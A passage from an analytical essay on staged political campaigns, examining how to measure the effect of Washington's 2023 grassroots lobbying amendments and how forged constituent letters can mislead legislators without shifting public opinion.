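Counting registrations would not settle the question either. If 40 campaigns register in the year before a law and 60 in the year after, 20 previously unregistered campaigns may have started registering, or there may have been 20 more campaigns. Washington State's 2023 amendments to its grassroots lobbying law would allow a better test. A researcher could ask random panels of residents in Washington and in a state that had not changed its law to forward every political appeal they received, then look up each sponsor in that state's register. If the registered share rose from 50 to 80 per cent in Washington and stayed level in the other state, the researcher could credit the amendments with much of the increase. Residents' old emails might supply the figures for the period before the amendments.

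Companies can also respond to a law by withdrawing, as Google and Meta did from political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal moved some campaigning out of the public ad libraries that investigators had relied on. Those libraries were already incomplete because they frequently leave out boosted posts, which are ordinary posts that a user pays the platform to show to more people, according to the Integrity Institute's *Defining Online Paid Content*.

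### Readers and officials

The experiments mostly measure how much the average reader's opinion changes, which is usually a few points at most. But a staged campaign can matter in a debate over a bill without changing public opinion, if it misleads an official who has to vote on it.

Suppose that a legislator represents 700,000 people. A staged campaign reaches a tenth of them and persuades one in 100 of those it reaches. That is 700 people, or 0.1 per cent of the district, far too few for any poll to detect. Meanwhile the legislator's office has received 50 genuine letters, 30 for the bill and 20 against, and the campaign adds 40 forged ones against. Support in the mailbag falls from

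30 ÷ 50 = 60 per cent to 30 ÷ 90 = 33 per cent.

A legislator who treats the mail as a sample of the district would now believe that two-thirds of its residents oppose the bill. That legislator, who will vote on the bill, may have changed their mind even though hardly any voters have.

Experiments on ordinary people make the first part of this mechanism plausible. Zerback and Töpfl found that readers misjudged public opinion after seeing only a few comments. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) promoted opinions of unknown origin. When it promoted the second most popular opinion, that opinion overtook the leading one in 70 per cent of cases. Officials may be harder to fool because their staff see form letters every week, and officials also have other reasons for their votes. Tom Perriello, for example, received forged letters against the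 2009 climate bill and supported it anyway.

Better labels for readers would do little about this problem, because a legislator's staff see the letters and the totals but not the advertisement or the payment that produced them. The sponsor's name would have to accompany the letter to inform the official.
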